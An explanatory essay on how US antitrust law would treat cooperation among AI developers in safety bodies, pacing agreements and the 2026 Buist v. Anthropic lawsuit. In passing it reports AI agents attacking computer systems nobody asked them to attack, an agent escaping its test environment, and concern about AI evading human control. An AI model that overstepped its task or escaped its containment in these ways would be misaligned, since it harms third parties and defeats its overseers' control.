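# Antitrust law and the risk that AI safety bodies become cartels of incumbents

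## What antitrust law forbids and what an AI safety body does

Antitrust law protects competition between businesses. Its oldest target is agreements between rivals. Companies that should be competing for customers can instead agree to fix prices, divide the market or keep a newcomer out, which harms customers. The central statute in the United States is the Sherman Act of 1890. Congress added the Clayton Act and the Federal Trade Commission Act in 1914.

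To make AI safer, frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) want to agree to test each other's models, warn each other of attacks and write common standards. Some also want to be free to slow development together. A safety body is an organisation through which they jointly set, check or enforce such practices.

When engineers from six rival companies meet to compare dangerous faults in their models, they may come away with better safeguards. They may also learn when each rival plans its next release, or agree on a test so expensive that no other company can afford to pass it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an agreement to slow the rollout of new capabilities is ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. The answer depends first on what the statutes forbid.

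### The statutes

Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court decided long ago that the Act forbids only unreasonable restraints, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains in its guide to the antitrust laws. Read literally, the Act would forbid a great deal of normal business. The FTC gives the example of two people who form a partnership, and so stop competing with each other and in some sense restrain trade. Under Section 1, a plaintiff has to show both an agreement and an unreasonable restraint. A company that decides by itself to hold back a model has agreed with nobody, so Section 1 does not apply to it.

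Section 2 covers monopolisation, attempts to monopolise and conspiracies to do so. A company acting alone can break this law by gaining or keeping monopoly power through improper means, but being large is not in itself an offence. Section 2 would matter to a safety body if, for example, a dominant developer used the body's rules to protect its position.

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair methods of competition". The ban covers every violation of the Sherman Act, plus some harmful practices that the Sherman Act does not clearly cover. Only the FTC can bring a case under Section 5.

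### How courts judge an agreement

Under the per se rule, some agreements are illegal whatever their justification. The FTC lists agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or rig bids. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), the legal researcher Nicholas Felstead adds agreements to restrict output, meaning to make or sell less than the parties otherwise would. In one of his examples, two AI companies promise not to undercut each other so that both can keep funding safety research. A court could treat that as price fixing, and funding safety research would then be no defence.

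The per se rule saves work by letting judges who have repeatedly seen a kind of agreement do harm presume the harm and skip the economic evidence, though this sometimes condemns an arrangement that did none. Courts have kept some discretion not to apply the rule to unfamiliar arrangements, or to products that could not exist without agreement among competitors. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on the rules of the game before they can sell tickets to it.

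A "quick look" is a shortened inquiry for agreements that are not on the per se list but whose harm is obvious. In a 1999 case about a dental association, the Supreme Court said it applies where someone with "even a rudimentary understanding of economics" could see that customers would suffer. The plaintiff can skip the detailed proof of market harm, and the defendants must justify the agreement immediately.

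Most antitrust cases, Felstead notes, fall under the rule of reason. Here the court studies the market and the agreement's actual effect on it, to separate restraints that hurt consumers from restraints that stimulate competition. The standard account of the procedure comes from the U.S. Supreme Court in *Ohio et al. v. American Express Co. et al* (2018), where both sides accepted a test in three steps:

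1. The plaintiff must prove that the agreement has a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market.
2. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendant must show a procompetitive reason for the agreement.
3. If the defendant succeeds in turn, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same benefit.

The first step can be hard for plaintiffs. American Express charged shops higher fees than its rivals did, and its contracts barred shops from steering customers towards another card at the till. The federal government and several states sued in 2010, arguing that the ban raised the fees shops paid. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that higher fees for shops were not enough, because a card network serves shops and cardholders at once. The plaintiffs had not shown that card transactions as a whole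 cost more than they would in a competitive market, or that there were fewer of them. The number of transactions had grown. The plaintiffs therefore lost at the first step, and American Express never had to justify its contracts.

SCOTUSblog, a news site about the Court, points out that those contracts were vertical, meaning they were between a network and the shops that used it. A safety body is a horizontal agreement, one among competitors, and the per se rule applies mainly to horizontal agreements. The developers would first have to persuade the court to use the three steps instead of that rule.

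Suppose five developers agree to test whether each other's models could help someone make biological weapons, and none may release a model until the other four have reported. A plaintiff shows that the agreement delayed releases by months and that the delay harmed customers, which meets step one. The developers reply that outside testers catch faults that a company's own staff miss, and that businesses buy more of a product they can trust. The plaintiff answers that the five could have shared their findings without delaying one another's releases. On those facts, a court would probably allow the testing but might strike down the waiting rule.

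### Who can sue, and for how much

The Justice Department and the FTC bring civil antitrust cases, but only the Justice Department can obtain criminal sanctions, according to the FTC. For a Sherman Act crime, a company can be fined up to $100 million, and an individual can be fined up to $1 million and imprisoned for up to ten years. Prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for intentional and clear violations such as price fixing, so engineers who compare test results have little reason to fear prison. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents and can also enforce their own states' antitrust laws.

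Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust suits. They cannot sue under the FTC Act, but the Clayton Act lets anyone harmed by a Sherman Act violation sue for treble damages (three times the proven loss) and recover attorneys' fees if they win. The U.S. Department of Justice says treble damages are meant to give private parties an adequate reason to take on expensive antitrust litigation.

Suppose an unlawful agreement raises the price of a chatbot subscription by $2 a month for one year, and ten million people subscribe. Each subscriber loses $24, which nobody would sue over alone, but their combined loss is $240 million. A court that found for them would award triple that amount, $720 million, plus legal fees. If the Justice Department also won a criminal conviction, the maximum fine could rise to twice the victims' loss, or $480 million.

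Even if the Justice Department and the FTC both announced that they would take no action against a safety body, a subscriber or a rival could still bring a private antitrust suit against it.

### Collusion and exclusion

A safety body can harm competition through collusion or exclusion. Collusion is an agreement among competitors to compete less with one another. Exclusion means using their joint power to keep a rival out of the market or raise its costs.

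A safety body can reduce competition among its members without shutting out other companies, or the reverse. For example, a body open to any developer could have its members promise to release nothing above a set level of capability for a year. This would shut nobody out, and a company that declined to join would benefit because its strongest rivals were holding back. But customers would wait a year for better models. Alternatively, a body's six members could keep cutting prices and competing to release models first, but award a safety seal only to models that had passed tests in a members-only laboratory, and persuade cloud companies to host only models with the seal. The six would compete as hard as before, but a seventh company could no longer bring its models to market.

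Collusion and exclusion cases also need different evidence. Customers are the natural plaintiffs in a collusion case, and they will look for higher prices, later releases or worse products. An excluded rival has to show what it was denied or had to pay, and that this harmed competition as well as its own business.

Admitting every developer to a safety body removes the complaint that some were excluded, but it can make collusion worse. If members agree to slow development, customers have the least choice when every supplier has signed. Such an agreement also gives members a motive to exclude outsiders, since members lose sales for as long as outsiders don't slow down too.

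Critics of the AI companies have already made both accusations. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that subscribers sued the four developers in September 2026 for collusion, alleging that a coordinated slowdown made their subscriptions worth less. The Trump administration's objection sounds more like exclusion. When AI companies sought a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together, the administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In business slang, a moat is whatever keeps competitors away from a company's customers.

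### What a safety body might do

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes several ways AI companies could cooperate, including joint testing, incident sharing, common standards and pauses in development. A body with more authority could also certify models and punish members who break its rules. Each activity carries some risk of both harms, though in very different proportions.

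| Activity | What it involves | How it could become collusion | How it could become exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint testing | Members test each other's models or build tests together | Testers learn a rival's release plans | Outsiders cannot use the tests |
| Incident sharing | Members tell each other about failures, attacks and near misses | Reports reveal commercial plans | Outsiders hear of an attack too late |
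| Standards | Members write common rules for tests and safeguards | Members agree not to offer better safeguards than the rules require | Only large companies can afford to comply |
| Certification | The body attests that a model meets the rules | Members use the certificate to police a limit on features | Buyers avoid models without a certificate |
| Discipline | The body fines, suspends or expels members | Penalties hold members to a limit on competition | An expelled company loses its customers |
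| Pacing | Members deliberately limit how fast their best models improve | The limit itself reduces what customers can buy | Members press outsiders to accept the limit |

Members of a safety body could share information about incidents for years without affecting a price or a release date, whereas the purpose of a pacing agreement is to restrain its members.

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's models, without a safety body to organise the work. They tested only models that were already public. Felstead suggests they may have feared that testing unreleased models would attract regulators, but this is a guess, and companies have other reasons to keep unreleased models from competitors.

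### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest existing thing to an AI safety body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the non-profit in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Those six were still its members in June 2026, when its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives (*The AI Security Landscape*, 2026). SpaceXAI, a defendant in the September lawsuit alongside three of the six, was not a member.

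Members fund the Frontier Model Forum through fees, and a board of their representatives oversees it, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. The Forum does not lobby. It is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in fiscal year 2024 and $3 million in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

Most of the Frontier Model Forum's work is of three kinds. It publishes guidance on topics such as how to test a model for biological risk and when a result should trigger stronger safeguards. It helps fund outside research through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million pool from the founding companies and several philanthropists; one grant went to a 322-question test of whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. Since March 2025, it has also run an agreement for members to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from attackers, and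 capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) by February 2026.

The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements ensure antitrust compliance. But Meserole told the subcommittee that companies need clear guidance on what security information they may share under existing antitrust law.

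Nothing in this list looks much like collusion. The agreement covers dangers rather than prices or launch dates, and the Forum does not report certifying models, punishing members or limiting anyone's development. Exclusion is the more natural concern, because entry is selective. An applicant must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The Forum defines these generously, as models that outperform all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a company slightly behind the leaders can qualify. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* also requires applicants to have safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release, and to commit to at least three years of financial support. A small developer may well fail to meet the capability or funding requirement. How much exclusion would hurt it depends on whether it needs what the members share. The Forum has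 said it intends to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies.

People who want an AI body with more authority often point to three older industry organisations in the United States. Nuclear plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. It inspects its members' plants and circulates lessons from their mistakes, and advocates cite it because competent peers do the checking. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces reliability standards for the power grid under federal oversight, and advocates like that these standards are compulsory across the industry. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) licenses and disciplines stockbrokers, also under federal oversight, and advocates point to its power to fine a firm or expel it from the business.

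## When public statements and parallel conduct count as an agreement

Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a developer that reads of a rival's delay can independently decide to delay its own model without violating it. But courts can infer an agreement from companies' conduct and their executives' public statements, even if the companies never signed anything or spoke to each other. This inference is difficult when the same conduct would also make sense for a company acting alone.

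### Copying a rival

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. One raises its price by five cents in the morning, and the other matches it by noon. Each owner can see the other's prices and knows that the other would match a cut within hours, so prices may settle about as high as if the owners had met and fixed them. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism. It is lawful, partly because a court could hardly order an owner to ignore a competitor's prices.

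In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court held that to prove a conspiracy, a plaintiff needs evidence that tends to exclude independent action and shows "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". Monsanto, which made weedkillers, had stopped supplying Spray-Rite, a discount distributor, after other distributors complained about its low prices. The Court said this sequence was not enough to prove a conspiracy, since manufacturers hear complaints all the time and may have their own reasons for dropping a customer. But Spray-Rite had further evidence, and the Court upheld the verdict against Monsanto. Monsanto had pressed another price-cutting distributor to charge its suggested prices and, when that failed, complained to the distributor's parent company. The distributor then told Monsanto that it would comply.

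While *Monsanto* concerned proof at trial, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) concerns the complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. If a judge lets a complaint go forward, the case enters discovery, in which the plaintiffs can demand the defendants' emails and question their executives under oath. Discovery is so expensive that some companies settle to avoid it. In *Twombly*, consumers sued the regional telephone companies that had inherited the old Bell monopoly's local networks. Congress had opened local telephone service to competition in 1996, but none of these companies had seriously tried to enter another's territory. The plaintiffs inferred that the companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territories. They also quoted the head of one company, Qwest, who had told a newspaper that entering a neighbour's territory might bring in "a quick dollar but that doesn't make it right".

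The Court ruled 7–2 against the consumers. Each company had an obvious reason to stay in its own territory, where it had long been the monopolist. The justices also read the rest of the interview, in which the Qwest chief had called the newcomers' business model unsustainable. Under *Twombly*, a complaint must contain enough facts to make an agreement plausible, and parallel conduct is not enough if independent choice would explain it equally well.

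Lower courts look for "plus factors", facts that make an agreement more likely than independent copying. These include conduct that would hurt a company unless its rivals did the same, a sudden break with past practice that nothing in the market explains, and a burst of private contact between rivals just before they act. In *Kendall v. Visa* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also required plaintiffs to specify who did what, with whom, where and when.

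Suppose a developer finds that its new model can break out of a test environment, postpones the release and publishes the test. Three rivals run the same test, get the same result and postpone their own models within two weeks. The shared discovery explains the delays without any agreement. Suppose instead that the three rivals postponed without finding the fault, that each was about to overtake the first developer, and that executives from all four had held a call the evening before. Each rival would have had little reason to give up the lead unless the others were holding back too, so a court could reasonably infer an agreement.

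### Invitations made in public

The leading case on agreement without direct contact is *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of a dominant Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients in each letter. The manager demanded that when their films moved to cheaper cinemas, those cinemas charge at least 25 cents and not show the films in double bills. Otherwise the chain would stop showing the distributors' films in its best cinemas. The distributors largely complied. The government had no direct evidence that they had discussed the demands with each other.

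The Supreme Court still found a conspiracy among the distributors. Each knew that the others had the same letter, and each risked losing business if it complied alone, but together they stood to gain. The plan also departed sharply from how they had operated before. The Court held it was enough that the distributors knew "concerted action was contemplated and invited" and then took part in it.

An essay addressed to a whole industry resembles that letter in that every rival knows every other rival has read it. But executives also use public statements to tell investors about their plans and warn the public about dangers, and courts do not want to punish them for doing so.

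Passengers relied on such evidence in two airline cases, with different results. In 2015, they sued the four largest US airlines, whose executives had repeatedly praised "capacity discipline", an industry phrase for adding seats slowly. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in 2016, finding that the statements and the airlines' limited growth together made an agreement plausible. Southwest later settled for $15 million and American for $45 million. In the other case, an AirTran executive told investors in 2008 that the company would rather follow Delta than go first in charging for checked bags. Delta announced a fee about two weeks later, and AirTran followed within days. Passengers sued and got past the motion to dismiss, but they lost before trial in 2017 because the evidence from discovery fitted independent decisions just as well.

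If nobody accepts a public invitation to collude, there is no agreement and Section 1 does not apply, but the FTC can still act under Section 5. In 2006 it brought a case against Valassis, which printed newspaper coupon booklets and had one major rival. The head of Valassis had told investors on a conference call that the company would end a price war if the rival did the same. The FTC did not allege that the rival had accepted, and Valassis settled. AI subscribers have to sue under Section 1, so they must prove that someone accepted the invitation.

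### Shared auditors and industry associations

Rivals can also reach an agreement through someone they all deal with. Lawyers compare this to a wheel, with the go-between as the hub and its separate dealings with each rival as the spokes. A hub and spokes alone are an ordinary business arrangement. To prove a conspiracy among the rivals, a plaintiff must also show a rim, meaning an understanding that connects the rivals to each other.

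In the 1990s, Toys "R" Us persuaded leading toy makers to stop selling their most popular toys to discount warehouse clubs. The toy makers did not want to give up those sales alone, so the retailer brought them into agreement by passing assurances between them that the others would join. In 2000, a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding of a conspiracy.

The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in a 2015 case about guitars. Guitar Center, a retailer, had pressed instrument makers to set minimum advertised prices, and several did so within a few years. The plaintiffs pointed out that the makers had attended the same trade association meetings. The court upheld the dismissal of the suit, reasoning that each maker had its own motive to please its biggest customer and that attending meetings does not suggest an illegal agreement.

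Whether a shared safety auditor creates an agreement can depend on what it tells each developer. If it tests five developers' models and privately tells each one that its safeguards are too weak, all five may delay their releases without any agreement among them. If it tells each developer that the other four will wait provided that it waits too, it has done what Toys "R" Us did. A careful auditor would therefore keep each developer's plans from the others and let each make its own release decisions.

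The rules of a safety body run by its members can themselves be agreements among those members, even without a hidden go-between. *American Needle v. NFL* (2010) established this for a sports league. The teams of the National Football League had set up a joint company to license their logos, and in 2000 it gave Reebok the exclusive right to make hats with those logos. American Needle, a hat maker that lost its licence, sued. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the league's defence that it was a single business and could not conspire with itself. The teams were separate businesses that could have competed to license their logos, and the joint company's decision deprived the market of those "independent centers of decisionmaking". The Court did not decide whether the Reebok deal was unlawful, and sent the case back for judgment under the rule of reason.

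If the company representatives on the Frontier Model Forum's board told members to hold back any model that failed a certain test, a court would very probably treat the rule as an agreement among the six companies. Guidance that members may ignore is weaker evidence of an agreement, and belonging to the Forum proves little without evidence that a member supported or followed a particular restraint.

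Handing the rules to an independent company would not necessarily protect members from a claim that they had agreed on them. Visa and MasterCard began as associations of banks and later became public companies. In *Osborn v. Visa* (2015), a federal appeals court let customers pursue a claim that the banks had agreed on rules about cash machine fees, because the banks had adopted those rules while they controlled the networks and kept following them afterward.

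### Buist v. Anthropic

Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in federal court in Northern California on 18 September 2026. The plaintiffs are from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, and they describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They rely on press reports and executives' public statements. The complaint cites no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes.

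Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, and Stan between them give the sequence of events:

- **July 2026:** Senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.
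- **12 September:** Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing AI progress and strengthening safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.
- **14 September:** Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation. Amodei had asked in the essay for a narrow government waiver covering some safety conversations.
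- **15 September:** Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The plaintiffs want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They seek an injunction, a jury trial and treble damages for the value their subscriptions have allegedly lost. According to Huamani, they object to the four companies using an agreement to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company slowing down by its own choice or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They also don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, according to Stan. They therefore don't have to argue about motive, since companies with sincere fears can still make an agreement.

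**Was there an offer with terms?** The plaintiffs treat the essay as the offer. Section 1 does not require terms as precise as a contract's, but a vague proposal makes it hard to say what anyone committed to. The Texas letter specified a price, so a distributor could tell whether it was complying. Here, the plaintiffs allege that the AI companies agreed that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce". No developer could tell from that alone whether releasing a model in November would break the agreement. But "capacity discipline" did not specify a number of seats, and the judge in the airline case still let the passengers proceed.

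The plaintiffs' best evidence of acceptance is that three rivals endorsed the essay within a day. But an executive can agree that the industry should slow down without promising to slow down. Altman's later remark is also ambiguous. Huamani quotes him as welcoming a "federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements" and saying that OpenAI need not wait "to begin the work of providing this confidence". The plaintiffs can read this as a decision to coordinate without permission, but OpenAI can reply that "the work" meant showing the public that its models are safe.

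Lehane's confirmation is stronger in one way, because it establishes private contact. It does not establish what the companies discussed, which could have been joint testing or attacks on their models. It also leaves out SpaceXAI, so the case against that company seems to rest mostly on Musk's public reply, which is weak evidence of a commitment.

According to Stan, the plaintiffs use the request for a waiver as evidence of guilt. They argue that asking whether the conduct was lawful shows that the companies understood it as coordination, and that going ahead anyway shows intent. The request is weak evidence of coordination, because people often ask permission for things they have not yet done. Whether going ahead shows intent depends on what the companies then did. If they only compared test results, continuing without a waiver does not show intent to slow anything.

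Neither Huamani nor Stan describes a postponed model or a cancelled training run in the complaint, and the plaintiffs sued only six days after the essay appeared. Section 1 does not require such conduct, because the agreement itself is the violation. A price-fixing pact, for example, is illegal even if nobody carries it out. But plaintiffs who cannot produce the agreement usually prove it through conduct. The *Buist* plaintiffs so far have little conduct to cite, though they have plenty of communication, unlike the consumers in *Twombly*, who had years of parallel conduct and almost no communication between the companies.

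The case is weakest on whether subscribers have lost anything they can measure. A customer paying $20 a month would have paid about $4 in the six days between the essay and the lawsuit. Even if the pact had immediately made the service 5% less valuable, that customer would have lost 20 cents. Models also improve only when a company releases a new one, so on 18 September most subscribers were probably using exactly what they would have had without the pact.

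The loss could grow if a slowdown lasted. An economist might then compare the pace of new releases with the earlier trend, but a shortage of computing power or a fault found in testing could also explain a slower pace. The plaintiffs accept that each company is free to slow down on its own, so they would have to separate the delay caused by the agreement from the delay each company would have chosen anyway.

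The request for an injunction avoids some of this difficulty, because the Clayton Act lets a plaintiff seek one against threatened harm without waiting for a loss. The plaintiffs would still have to prove the agreement, and the court would probably order the companies to stop coordinating rather than to develop AI faster.

The plaintiffs' best argument against a motion to dismiss would combine the July statement with *Interstate Circuit*. The signatories acknowledged that competition discourages any company from slowing down alone, which gives each company a reason to seek assurances from its rivals. Amodei then proposed collective action where every rival could see it, the other three endorsed it, and at least three of the four companies had already been in private talks. At this stage the plaintiffs need only make an agreement plausible, and discovery could supply the emails and minutes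 they lack.

The companies can answer that their conduct has an obvious lawful explanation. Huamani reports that growing concern about AI evading human control prompted the recent discussion of pacing. Four executives alarmed by the same events might well endorse the same idea, just as the telephone companies each had their own reasons to stay in their own territories. The July signatories were asking the government to act, and antitrust law generally protects competitors who lobby together. The companies can also raise the question from *Kendall* of what exactly each of them agreed to do.

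The companies have the stronger argument. The evidence makes it plausible that three of them agreed to talk about safety, but the claim that they jointly committed to slow down is still largely inferred from endorsements. A judge could still let the case against Anthropic, OpenAI and Google continue, since the airline passengers' case was allowed to continue on vague statements, but the passengers could also point to years of limited growth.

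The plaintiffs' case would be much stronger if all four companies postponed models over the following year. The plaintiffs would then have the parallel conduct they now lack, and the September statements would serve as plus factors. Even a company that delayed a model entirely for its own reasons would come under suspicion. Its best protection would be records from the time of the decision, showing what its own tests found and that it would have waited whatever its rivals did.

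## Agreements to slow or limit AI development

Once a plaintiff proves that AI developers agreed to hold back their models, the court must choose between the per se rule and the rule of reason. The developers lose under the per se rule because the court will not consider their reasons for the agreement, but they can defend it under the rule of reason.

### Output restrictions

Courts treat output restrictions much like price fixing because they have the same effect. If every oil producer in a region pumps a fifth less, the price of oil rises even if the producers never discuss prices. An agreement to slow AI development might not change subscription prices, but customers would then pay the same $20 a month for a weaker model than they would otherwise get.

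The leading case, *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), concerned college football. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs college sport in the United States, limited how many games were televised and how often any one team could appear. It also effectively set the price networks paid. The universities of Oklahoma and Georgia sued because they wanted to sell more of their games. The Supreme Court wrote that judges ordinarily condemn limits on output under the per se rule "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high".

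The Court then declined to apply that rule to the NCAA, because teams must cooperate to stage a game and so some restraints "are essential if the product is to be available at all". The Court had reasoned similarly in 1979 about music licences. Thousands of composers had pooled their songs so that a broadcaster could pay one fee to play any of them, an arrangement no composer could have offered alone.

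Because of the exception, the Court considered the NCAA's justifications for the plan, but the NCAA still lost. Seven of the nine justices concluded that colleges would have televised more games, at lower prices, without the plan. The NCAA argued that televised games kept people away from stadiums, but the Court replied that the NCAA could not protect ticket sales by limiting the supply of a competing product.

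AI developers fit this exception poorly because each already builds and sells models without the others' help. Joint testing fits it better, since a company cannot have a rival's engineers test its unreleased model unless the rival agrees. A pause is harder to fit. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a court could treat a pause as an agreement among rivals not to build or launch new models, in which case the per se rule would apply.

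### Naked and ancillary restraints

Some promises not to compete make a useful deal possible. A baker who sells a shop may promise the buyer not to open another one next door, because otherwise nobody would pay much for the shop. Lawyers call such a promise an ancillary restraint because it serves a larger, lawful arrangement and is reasonably necessary to it. A naked restraint serves no larger arrangement. Courts judge ancillary restraints under the rule of reason, and naked limits on price or output under the per se rule.

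The distinction comes from an 1898 case about six makers of iron pipe, who had divided up cities and rigged their bids. They argued that their prices were reasonable. William Howard Taft, then an appeals judge, replied that the pipe makers had no joint business for the price fixing to serve, so it did not matter whether the prices were reasonable.

If two AI developers lend each other unreleased models for testing, a promise not to copy what the testers see is ancillary, because neither company would hand over its model without it. If the same two companies do no joint testing and only promise to release nothing more capable than their current models for a year, the promise is naked. Many safety arrangements would combine joint work with a promise to wait. A court would ask whether the joint work could have gone ahead without the promise.

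### The carmakers and smog

The closest American precedent concerns carmakers. In the early 1950s, researchers traced much of the smog in Los Angeles to cars. The carmakers began working on the problem together through their trade body, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, and in 1955 agreed to share their patents on pollution controls free of charge. They presented this as a way to clean the air sooner.

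In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls. Under the alleged agreement, no company would install a new device until the others were ready. The department said that in 1961 the companies had agreed to wait until the 1963 models to install a simple device on cars sold outside California, though they could have done it a year earlier. The device returned leaked gases to the engine to be burned.

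A second alleged delay concerned exhaust controls in California. State law would require the controls once officials had approved at least two devices. The carmakers said they could not be ready before the 1967 models. In June 1964 the state approved four devices, all from outside suppliers, which required carmakers to fit exhaust controls to their 1966 models. Within months the carmakers announced that they could have their own controls ready for those models.

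The car companies had a strong motive to agree to wait before installing pollution controls. The controls made a car more expensive and did little for its buyer, since everyone in the city breathed the same air. If one company had fitted a working device, regulators would have known it was possible and could have required the others to fit one too.

The case ended before trial in October 1969, when a federal court approved a settlement in which the companies admitted nothing. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential information about the technology, and it required them to license the shared patents free of charge. No judge decided whether the conduct was illegal or which test applied, so the case is better evidence of what the government will challenge than of what a court would hold. In a later suit, the Ninth Circuit held in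 1973 that farmers could not claim damages for smog-damaged crops because they had no part in the market that the alleged conspiracy had restrained.

An AI safety body could repeat this conduct quite closely. Its members might agree not to launch a costly new monitor for biological misuse until all of them are ready, so that no government can point to one company and ask why the others lag behind. Calling the agreement a safety standard would not help them legally, because they would be holding back a safeguard.

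An agreement to slow AI development holds back the hazard instead. Customers want more capable models and competition supplies them quickly, but much of the danger falls on people who don't buy them. Slower development could therefore help the public overall while leaving AI customers worse off. This is a legal problem for the developers, because courts mainly consider how an agreement affects competition in the market where the companies sell. The Justice Department sued the carmakers on the ground that rivals should compete to develop technology, even though the delay may have saved car buyers a little money.

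It is also hard for outsiders to judge whether a company's stated reason for a delay is sincere. The carmakers said they needed more time for engineering, and an AI developer might say the same. A developer that stopped because its model failed a published test can at least show a court the test result.

### What the AI companies proposed in 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps in September:

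1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Developers in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make models safe and that outsiders confirm it, not that companies halt training. The essay gave two reasons for urgency: AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

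Only the second step looks like an agreement under Section 1, and Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. But the essay's argument that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage" could hurt the companies in court. A company that slows down alone loses customers to faster rivals. If all of them slow down, none loses customers this way, and a plaintiff would say that the purpose of an output restriction is to spare companies this loss.

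In November the emphasis moved towards legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a federal law, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in more detail:

- **Risk assessment:** Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
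- **Testing:** Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- **Embedded evaluators:** Every frontier developer would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement:** A much more capable new model might have to wait before helping to build its successors.
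- **Pacing:** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Companies that obey such a law have not conspired, and lobbying for one is protected from antitrust liability. Anthropic also acted alone, adopting an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research on future ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Neither step raises a Section 1 problem if no rival had promised anything in return.

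OpenAI's leaders proposed something closer to a joint restriction. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports Altman and Brockman's argument that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped its test environment, and said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

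Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Better models score lower, so a limit would bar developers from going below a certain score.

The proposal left out where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that crossed it. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That vagueness helps the companies in court. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* have struggled to show what anyone promised, and an agreed perplexity score would give future plaintiffs a precise term to check.

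The antitrust risk also depends on whether developers adopt a limit individually or together. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity as a shared measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says developers could follow Pachocki's plan individually, each committing not to cross "common limits" until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. There is no agreement if each developer really chooses its own limit, but a court would find that hard to believe if four companies chose the same score after discussing it.

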